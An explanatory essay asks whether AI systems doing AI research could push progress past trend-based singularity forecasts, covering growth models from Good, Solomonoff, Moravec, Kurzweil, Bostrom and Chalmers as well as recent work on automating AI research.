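# Could a Superintelligence Accelerate Its Own Development Beyond Forecast Trends?

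## What trend forecasts of a singularity leave out

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes so rapidly that people can no longer predict or control what follows. In most accounts, the trigger is a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good described the classic mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Forecasters have since proposed many dates for the singularity, and several of the best known are trend-based, meaning that the forecaster fitted a curve to past progress and extended it without modelling who or what does the work.

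Human researchers and engineers made the progress that the curve describes, but the forecaster uses it to date an event after which humans would no longer do most of the work. If the machines that take over think faster than humans, if companies can copy them by the thousand, and if each generation builds a more able successor, then the pace of human progress is poor evidence of the pace that follows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised a version of this objection in 2007 against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecast extends existing trends unchanged past the arrival of machines that can improve themselves.

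On its own, the objection proves less than its proponents usually want. It removes a reason to trust the trend once the workforce changes, but it does not show how fast progress would then be, and progress could fall below the trend as well as rise above it. Concluding that progress will beat the trend requires further premises about how much research speeds up when AI does it and how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

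### The forecasts at issue

One of the most famous of these curves tracks world population rather than computing. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a formula to 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that the formula reached infinity on 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the population biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

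Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* extrapolated the exponential growth of computing to predict a singularity in 2045, a date he repeated in 2024. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a growth model to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, since 10,000 BCE. The model's median estimate of when output becomes infinite is 2047.

Forecasters now also extrapolate from much shorter data series that measure AI directly. The research group Epoch AI publishes a general capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and has extended its recent linear trend to January 2027. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes time horizons, which measure capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from early 2026, argues that the recent tenfold yearly growth in time horizons suggests a median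 of about three years until artificial general intelligence, or AI of broadly human ability.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Suppose a quantity is 1 in year 0 and 2 in year 10. Three common kinds of growth fit these observations equally well.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
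| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 200 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | no value |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so the doubling time stays constant, at ten years in this example. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the level. The first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit in before year 20. At year 5 the three columns lie within 0.2 of one another, a gap that measurement error could easily hide.

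One equation covers all three. Let X be the level reached so far, and suppose it grows each year by gX^φ, where g is a constant and φ expresses how strongly past achievement helps the next advance. Growth is linear when φ = 0 and exponential when φ = 1. When φ is above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date; the last column of the table has φ = 2. Sandberg discusses this equation in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and notes that some economists rule out values of φ above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too hasty, since a model can fit present and near-future growth well and still stop applying later.

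A mathematical singularity is the date at which a growth equation reaches infinity. No real quantity can become infinite, so the equation must fail before that date. The mathematics does not determine when it fails, how large the quantity grows before then, or whether anything remarkable happens on the predicted date.

The population curve has now reached its end date. Its doubling time is always roughly half the time left before that date. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the population therefore had to double about every 30 years in 1960, every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. One year before the end, the formula gives 179 billion people, while the actual population is a little over 8 billion. Yet the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections stayed relatively accurate through the 1980s and began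 to falter only around 1993.

Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula does leave this out, but the criticism is rather unfair to the paper. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster expected some limit to intervene. The closing pages of von Foerster's paper support this. There, he and his colleagues call for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to a little over two children.

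Two lessons from this episode apply to AI. The curve's impossible endpoint was no reason to dismiss it in 1960, because it described the next three decades of growth fairly well. It failed when the people who generated the data began to behave differently, a change that slowed growth and that the formula had no term for. The objection to singularity forecasts is that they also leave out a change in behavior, but one that would speed growth up.

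### What the AI measures capture

The ECI combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, into one number. Epoch AI uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each benchmark is from the overlapping results of many systems, so that good performance on a hard test counts for more. The index can therefore compare systems released years apart, even when any single test goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved in that time. Epoch chose the units for convenience, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A single score means nothing by itself, but a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which has no maximum. The index has the same faults as its benchmarks. Developers can tune a model for particular tests, and a highly specialised system may score low despite being very good at its specialty.

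Using data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The top score among models without that ability rose by 6 points a year. Extending the current trend gives a top score of about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176.

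People often misread time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures them. METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human working time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are therefore human working time, and the system usually finishes such tasks several times faster. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the system could replace an employee for two hours, because the tasks are tidy and self-contained, a computer can score them, and the human times come from people with no prior knowledge of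 the project. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In an update to the series, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 and about 131 days for models from 2023 onward. METR had earlier compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better.

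Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the scale used to measure it. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is a doubling about every 130 days, which is very close to METR's recent figure, although the two periods do not match exactly. Because the same progress is linear on the ECI and exponential in time horizon, a straight ECI line is weak evidence about the growth of anything else, such as research output or economic value. Neither scale defines a score for superintelligence, so anyone who uses these trends to forecast when it will arrive must first decide what score would count.

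Progress can also depart from a trend line without AI doing research. Epoch's line for non-reasoning models reaches about 144 when extended to June 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, and the best overall description was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves also fit individual measures well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. Those three measures emphasize programming and mathematics, and the fourth, which tests models under tight resource limits, showed no acceleration. The choice of curve therefore depends heavily on the forecaster's view of what drives progress, which a trend-based forecast omits.

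### Self-improvement, acceleration and explosion

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help design better AI systems, which then help design still better ones. This does not necessarily accelerate progress, since each round may help a little less than the one before. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without additional human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

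The exponent φ separates these cases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to algorithmic efficiency, which rises as less computing power is needed to reach a given capability. Here φ is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by 1% and outside inputs stay the same. If φ is less than 1, the growth rate falls and the process fizzles out, even if AI does all the research. If φ is exactly 1, growth is steady and exponential. If φ is greater than 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining, though possibly only for a while, because the response can weaken as some input runs short. On this analysis, an explosion need not follow once machines can design better machines, although Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would.

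The same model gives the objection an exact form. The total response has two parts:

φ = (effect of past discoveries on the next one) + (effect of better algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research)

While humans do nearly all the research, the second part is close to zero. A curve fitted to that period reflects the first part and any growth in staff and computing power at the time. It gives almost no information about the second part, which matters more as AI takes over more of the work. To know whether the total then exceeds 1, someone has to measure the quantities involved.

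An observer can't tell from the speed of AI progress whether self-improvement has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, analogous to the one epidemiologists use for infections. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next when the number is above 1, and fade when it is below 1. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1, if something other than feedback is driving it. The number can also pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, so a smooth trend to date is compatible with either condition.

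*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the different ways writers define all of these terms. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. According to a METR research note, some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. An engineer who says self-improvement has begun and an economist who denies it may therefore agree on all the facts. Definitions of "intelligence explosion" vary too. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that capability reaches infinity in finite time, which is a stricter condition than compressing years of progress into months.

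The word "singularity" is used even more loosely. Sandberg lists nine meanings, including accelerating change, the arrival of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and infinite progress, which he says few if any people find plausible. He complains that the word has led critics to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and to dismiss it as physically impossible. By July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was applying the word to the present, while describing a continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point.

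### Speed before and after superintelligence

The objection often conflates how soon superintelligence will arrive with how fast progress will be once it exists. A superintelligence cannot do any work before it exists, so it cannot hasten its own arrival, but weaker AI systems can hasten it. A model that writes code, runs experiments or proposes training methods helps develop its successors, even if it falls well short of the best human researchers.

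A hypothetical example separates the speedup from weaker AI systems from the speedup due to superintelligence itself. Suppose a trend line puts superintelligence ten years away, but after four years AI assistance doubles the rate at which capability rises. The remaining six years' worth of progress then takes three years, so superintelligence arrives after seven years, three years early because of the weaker systems. If superintelligence then raises the rate to ten times the original, the next ten years' worth of progress on the trend line takes one year, which saves another nine.

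Either of these effects could occur without the other. If AI helps little with research until it can match human researchers in every part of the job, a trend forecast could be accurate about when superintelligence arrives but badly wrong about the years that follow. If weaker systems speed up research a great deal and exhaust the easier discoveries, superintelligence could arrive early but have less room to speed up research further.

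*METR Time Horizons* deals with the period before superintelligence in a footnote. If the recent pace lasted through 2027, models in early 2028 would have horizons of around six months. By the essay's guess, that is enough to make research inside AI companies about twice as fast and bend the curve upward from there. The essay's main expectation is a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but the footnote at least allows for weaker systems speeding up research. Of the forecasts above, Kurzweil's is the most clearly open to the objection. He expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, so machines able to do a researcher's job would exist for sixteen years while progress kept to the same curve.

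Some who raise this objection conclude that the trend will steepen, because AI can add research effort far faster than companies and universities ever added people. Others answer that the trend already includes machine help, since engineers have long used each generation of computers and software to build the next. Still others accept that AI will do the research but expect the feedback to weaken, because good ideas become harder to find and experiments still take computing power and time.

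## The case that AI would outrun the trend

Those who expect AI to beat the trend argue that AI researchers, unlike human ones, would be products of their own research, so each success would improve or enlarge the workforce for the next project. Writers have made this argument in several forms since 1959, and later writers have been more exact about what must be true for it to work.

### Good's argument

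Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly follow. His 1965 paper contains the version that most later writers quote. It concerns an "ultraintelligent machine", which Good defines as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. With its unstated premises written in, the argument runs:

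1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore a better designer of machines than any person.
4. Such a machine can design a machine better than itself.
5. Its successor can do the same, as can each machine after that, and the improvements add up.
6. Machine intelligence therefore leaves human intelligence far behind.

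By definition, the machine is a better designer than any person, but that alone doesn't show that it can design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies the missing step in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. A better designer than people can improve on that best machine, so the machine can design one better than itself.

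The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the repetition is only implicit in Good's text. A more serious omission, for anyone comparing his argument with a trend, is that Good gave no reason to think the improvements would come quickly. A machine that took thirty years to design a slightly better successor would satisfy every premise, yet progress would fall far behind any current trend line. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but that failed forecast concerned only when the process would begin.

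### Researchers who run on computers

Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research, and AI systems running on those computers then take over. The first doubling still takes two years. Each doubling makes the AI systems think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. Ten doublings take just under four years instead of twenty.

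Yudkowsky put the argument this way in a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. Chalmers quotes it and credits the underlying idea to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Read literally, the series is absurd, because the tenth doubling would take about a day and a half, and someone would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in that time. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity only if the time each pass through the loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

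Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used slower figures and a richer model, which tracks how many AI researchers a given budget can buy. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, which for c means the human community by itself. R is yearly spending on AI researchers. Then:

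dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

By the first equation, a budget adds researchers faster as computing gets cheaper. By the second, computing gets cheaper faster as the number of researchers rises. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that a community of fixed size 1 would halve the cost of computing every four years, roughly the rate he saw around him. Once the artificial community is as large as the human one, c is 2 and the cost halves every two years. Together the equations give:

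dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term makes the growth hyperbolic, so c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive budget. If one year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has (R = 1), that date is 4.6 years away. With a tenth of that budget it is 11.1 years away, and with a hundredth it is 21.5 years away, so cutting spending by 99% delays the date by only about 17 years.

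Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough in his view to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost 100 billion dollars, falling to 100 million by 2025. The 11-year case corresponds to spending ten million dollars a year from 2025. He did not believe in the infinity, but he thought the research community could easily grow a hundredfold in those 11 years. By his equations, a dollar would then buy about 8,700 times as much computing power as at the start, compared with about seven times as much at the old rate of one halving in price every four years.

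Almost all of that gap depends on assuming, as Yudkowsky's series does, that a research community of constant size and speed can keep halving the cost at the same rate forever. This would require that discoveries never get harder. Solomonoff saw that this was the weak point. The fall in cost had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted to having only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered.

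### Moravec's weaker assumptions

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec supposes that each unit added to the world's technical knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, by a fixed factor, so that V = exp(W). If a constant number of unassisted humans add to W at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If computers do the research, so that W grows at a rate proportional to V, speed in the model reaches infinity at a finite date.

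Moravec considered the most realistic case to be a mixture, in which humans keep working at a steady pace while computers add a contribution that grows with their speed. The table shows his solution for the case where humans alone would double computer speed every two years.

| Years before the end date | Share of research done by computers | Speed relative to the human-only trend |
|---|---|---|
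| 10 | 3% | 1.03 |
| 6 | 13% | 1.14 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 71% | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 29 |

Six years before the end date, computers do an eighth of the research, but speed is only 14% above the trend, or less than five months ahead of schedule. An exponential would still fit the data up to that point very well. A trend that has held well so far is therefore not evidence for or against the objection.

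Moravec thought V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He tried weaker versions, such as letting speed grow with the exponential of the square root of W, and growth still reached infinity in finite time. The same happened in a version with no exponential, where each computer's power and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, so total computing power is W². With humans working alone, that total would grow with the square of time, which is far slower than Moore's law. Once the computers contribute as well, it goes to infinity in finite time. Growth is an ordinary exponential only when total power is proportional to W.

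The acceleration therefore needs returns that are more than proportional, meaning an exponent φ above 1, but it doesn't need hardware that improves exponentially under human researchers. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows how quickly the time until growth becomes infinite lengthens as the exponent approaches 1. If the unit of time is how long exponential growth at the starting rate takes to multiply a quantity by about 2.7, growth becomes infinite after one unit with an exponent of 2, ten units with 1.1, and a hundred with 1.01. An exponent barely above 1 would hardly change a forecast for the next few decades.

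In a discussion with Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge, which Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil found an exponent above 1 difficult to justify on theoretical grounds. He preferred a formula in which the rate of growth equals the level multiplied by its logarithm. Growth under this formula eventually overtakes any exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord argues that recent economic models of AI overlook this intermediate kind of growth because their equations allow only powers of the current level. A proponent of the objection can accept the correction, since progress could far exceed a forecast without reaching a mathematical singularity.

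### What the human record can establish

Yudkowsky's argument against extending Moore's law past human-level AI is about the unit of time used to state the law. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the opening of Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, which first says that computing speed doubles every two years, then restates this as every two years of work, and finally as every two *subjective* years of work, meaning years as the researchers experience them.

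For human researchers the three statements are equivalent, because a human brain does about a year's thinking in a year, and the engineers behind every point on the curve had brains of roughly the same speed and design. Once researchers can think ten times faster, the statements give very different forecasts, and no amount of data from the human period can show which one is correct. A forecaster who extends the curve in calendar years is therefore assuming the first statement without evidence.

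In 2007 Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity. The accelerating-change school, which he associated with Kurzweil, extends smooth historical curves into the future. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that nobody can predict what minds smarter than humans will do. The intelligence-explosion school builds on Good's work. Popular accounts often combine all three, but Yudkowsky argued that they conflict, since Good's mechanism would break the curves that Kurzweil extends.

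Vinge made a related argument from biology. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. An observer who had measured the pace of evolution over millions of years would have had no basis for forecasting the pace of human technology. Sandberg reads Vinge's passage as a restatement of Good's argument. The passage does add a precedent, but it is a single case, and evolution is not much like a research laboratory.

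Engineers used computers to design computers throughout the period that Moore's law covers, so Yudkowsky also had to explain why this did not produce an explosion. His 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* imagines engineers at the chipmaker Intel working with computers ten years older or ten years newer than their own. He doubts that computers from 1998 would return progress to its 1998 level, or that computers from 2018 would make it ten times faster. On this view, the pace depends mostly on the engineers' own thinking, so better tools change it only moderately, and replacing the engineers would be a much larger change. Yudkowsky concedes that he doesn't work at Intel and can't say what would happen, so the example illustrates his position but doesn't test it.

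Yudkowsky's early forecast fared no better than Good's. His 1996 essay predicted a singularity by 2021, partly by extrapolating hardware trends. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing both the estimate and the hardware argument. The point about units does not depend on either, but it also gives no new forecast. Human history does offer some evidence, because the number of researchers grew while the speed of the brain stayed the same. Comparing progress with that growth is one way to estimate what a much larger workforce of any kind would achieve.

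### Optimization power and crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, divided the problem into two quantities:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making a system smarter, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The equation is true by definition, so it can't show that progress will accelerate, but any claim about acceleration must be about one of these two quantities.

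Crossover is the point after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from people outside it. Before crossover, a more capable system adds a little to a large human effort, but afterward optimization power rises with the system's own intelligence. In *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace uses an example to show how far an ordinary company is from that point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast as the last, so the feedback loop is far too weak to notice. Google would be near crossover only if its products did so much of its employees' work that making the products 10% better made the employees nearly 10% more productive.

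Growth after crossover depends on recalcitrance, or how much work each improvement takes. If the system supplies all the effort and each added unit of intelligence takes the same amount of work, growth is exponential. If each doubling takes the same amount of work, the doublings get shorter and the curve reaches infinity in a finite time, as in Solomonoff's model. Bostrom drew one such curve that reaches infinity at 18 months. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to a critic, quotes his caveat that recalcitrance would stop being constant near the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. He meant the curve only to illustrate that feedback has a larger effect once AI does most of the work.

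Bostrom nevertheless concluded that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not rule out decades. He expected optimization power to rise even before crossover, because a human-level system would attract investment. He also thought recalcitrance could be low, for example if a project could buy far more hardware, or if a new human-level system could read the whole internet and quickly learn what people already know.

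The second of these looks weaker now than it did in 2014. A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* asked why a system would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. Developers have since trained systems much weaker than that on enormous quantities of internet text, so they already have much of the gain from reading it. Grace did not find the argument as a whole convincing. She thought its most disputable step was the assumption that rapid progress at around human level must either become explosive by itself or mean that crossover is near. Many technologies attract more money and effort without ever producing most of their own inputs.

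### The premise that carries the weight

Chalmers divides the argument into premises so that critics can see which claims they would have to reject. He uses AI for systems at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for systems more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for superintelligence. His premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each premise assumes that no obstacle such as war, deliberate prevention or lack of interest stops the systems from using their abilities.

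The step from human-level AI to AI+ (AI more intelligent than humans) depends on how people build the first human-level systems. Some methods of producing intelligence can't be improved to produce greater intelligence. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better would not produce geniuses. Copying a brain more accurately stops helping once the copy is good. Chalmers thinks machine learning can produce greater intelligence, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

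Chalmers considers the most crucial assumption to be in the step from AI+ to superintelligence. This assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it is false, the machines could keep improving without ever becoming much more intelligent. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even an endless series of such gains would make the machines only about 21% more intelligent than the original.

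The thesis only has to hold for one type of system, over the range between human level and superintelligence, which might take a hundred steps to cross. Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need a general measure of intelligence, which many psychologists doubt exists. It can use a narrower ability, such as his example of programming, if systems with more of that ability are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Anyone who cares about some other ability, such as skill at medicine or diplomacy, must then show separately that it rises along with programming.

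If the proportionality thesis is granted, the argument establishes that superintelligence follows, but not that it follows soon. To argue that it follows soon, Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain. He defines "soon" as within decades, which is compatible with progress no faster than today's. To outrun a trend, then, the intelligence explosion must be combined with what he calls a speed explosion. If every two subjective years yield a machine that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, ten generations take just under four calendar years. The last machine is about a thousand times as fast as the first but only 2.6 times as intelligent, so nearly all the time saved comes from speed.

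### A workforce that enlarges itself

Recent versions of the argument start from how companies conduct AI research and don't require new chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers systems that can carry out all of AI development, from posing research questions to testing the finished model. Such systems could improve algorithms, training methods and data, and a company could run the improved software on the hardware it already had. The new software could start doing research almost at once, which avoids the manufacturing delay that makes Yudkowsky's series of chip generations so implausible.

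*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism as a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the argument is no longer made only by the philosophers and futurists who developed it. Eth and Davidson are also among the 22, so the two papers should not count as independent analyses.

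The case for the first part of the loop is that the AI workforce would be enormous from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate its size by dividing the number of tokens, or word fragments, that a company's AI systems can generate in a day by the number they generate when doing one researcher's daily work. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate around 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the few thousand the leading companies now employ. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

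The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that AI systems as good as top human researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. If they had to reason for a hundred times longer over each day's work, the central figure would fall to 200,000. The calculation also assigns all of the company's computing power for running models to research, leaving none for paying customers. Still, a rough estimate is enough to show that the AI workforce could be many times larger than the human one even after both adjustments.

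Estimating the pace of progress from the number of researchers is much harder, because a million researchers may duplicate one another's work or wait for the same computers. Chan and colleagues argue that a large effect is plausible because progress would probably slow dramatically if today's companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers worked at a tenth of the speed. That is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that adding a thousand times as many researchers would speed up progress to a similar degree.

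The second part of the loop would make research keep accelerating after an initial jump in speed. Once AI does all the research, according to Chan and colleagues, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Earlier technologies also had feedback loops, such as better chips running better tools for designing chips, but people still did most of the work between one advance and the next. As AI systems take over more of that work, each software advance speeds up more of the research that leads to the next.

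Mathematically, this is close to Solomonoff's model, with software efficiency in place of cheaper chips. Ord notes that Solomonoff and Moravec took the same approach decades before economists did. The recent models add an important term for discoveries getting harder. With that term, progress accelerates only if the returns to research effort exceed 1, meaning that better AI adds research capacity faster than the remaining problems get harder. This is the proportionality thesis in a form that researchers can try to measure. Eth and Davidson compared the recent rate of software improvement with the growth in human research effort behind it, and concluded that the feedback would probably outpace the rising difficulty.

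Several of the premises are empirical, and the arguments above cannot settle them. One is that AI can take over essentially all the tasks in AI research. If people still have to do a few slow tasks, those could limit the whole process, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would matter. Another premise is that the workforce can make progress without a matching increase in computing power for experiments. They consider the evidence on this mixed, and they have no direct evidence about how much long training runs would slow the loop. They think the data favor acceleration over diminishing returns, but the data are few and come from a period when computing power was also growing fast, which makes the contribution of research hard to isolate.

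Nobody knows how long an acceleration would last, either. Physical limits must eventually bring the returns below 1, but progress would depart much further from the trend if that happened after a millionfold improvement rather than a tenfold one. Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from AI had not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, but that the newest systems were probably getting close.

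## The case that the trend already includes machine help

Defenders of trend-based forecasts argue that machines took over parts of research long ago, so the data already include their help. Engineers used each generation of computers to design the next, and the results are part of the trend. If AI takes over the remaining work at roughly the pace at which earlier tools took over other parts, a forecaster can reasonably extend the curve, and anyone who adds an AI speedup on top counts the same help twice.

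Kurzweil makes this argument about a century of computing. Others make a similar argument about ten thousand years of economic growth, during which larger populations produced more ideas. The two records support quite different forecasts, so the reply depends heavily on which trend the forecaster is using.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought for 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. The points curved upward on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would make a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He argued that growth sped up because engineers with more powerful computers can design the next ones faster.

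The equations appear in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Then:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

By the first equation, computing power rises in step with knowledge. By the second, knowledge accumulates faster when computers are more powerful. Together they give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. To get the upward bend, Kurzweil adds the resources N that society devotes to computing and assumes that these grow exponentially too:

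dW/dt = c₂NV

The growth rate of W now rises exponentially, and the result is a double exponential.

These equations have no term for human researchers. In them, knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, from the mechanical calculators of 1900 to machines far more powerful than the brain, so the equations stay the same when AI systems replace the last engineers. In the formula Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century data, the doubling time falls smoothly from just over 14 months in 2000 to about 10.5 months in 2026 and just over 8 months in 2045.

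That smoothness is suspicious because a calculator in 1910 could do sums but could not design a better calculator. Human engineers must have produced nearly all the early growth, and the constant c₂ includes their work. Moravec also derived exponential growth from equations in which a fixed number of humans do all the work without machine help. A good fit to the data is therefore consistent with Kurzweil's explanation but is not evidence for it.

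The source of the acceleration is also debatable. Sandberg asks why the resources N should grow at a fixed rate of their own, when growing knowledge W would presumably enrich the economy that supplies them. If N responded to W at all, growth would reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's equations would give only ordinary exponential growth if spending on computing stopped rising, so the acceleration in this version is not self-sustaining.

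Kurzweil's second derivation of double-exponential growth does not rely on outside resources. He argues that a network's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value is proportional to n log n. If knowledge, W, works the same way, its growth rate includes a term W log W, which produces a double exponential.

He knew that a slightly stronger assumption, such as growth proportional to W², would give a true singularity. He rejected it because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the data matched a double exponential. The first reason is weak, since an equation can describe several decades well and fail before its endpoint. The data are a better reason, but an argument about what the internet is worth to its users is little evidence of how fast engineers make discoveries. His conclusion is also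 sensitive to small changes in the equation, since Ord shows that raising the logarithm in A log A to any power above 1 produces a singularity.

The 2001 essay also contains the opposing argument. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, and concludes that "one year would be like a millennium". In his scenario, they then redesign themselves to think even faster. His fitted formula does not include any of these effects.

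### Computers that design computers

Chip design is a good test of whether machine help shows up as acceleration, because it is about as close as industry has come to a technology that improves itself. Kurzweil cites computer-aided design as an example of the feedback he describes, and Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that such tools already freed people from most low-level drudgery. Software now does far more of the work. No team could place and connect the billions of transistors on a modern chip by hand, so engineers leave nearly all of that to software.

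Moore's law nevertheless kept a steady pace for decades. Fifty years of doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 33 million. The design software ran on these improving machines the whole time, yet the doubling time did not shrink to one year and then to six months. (Kurzweil's shorter doubling times measure something else. Smaller transistors also switch faster, so by his reckoning computing power quadrupled each time the transistor count doubled.)

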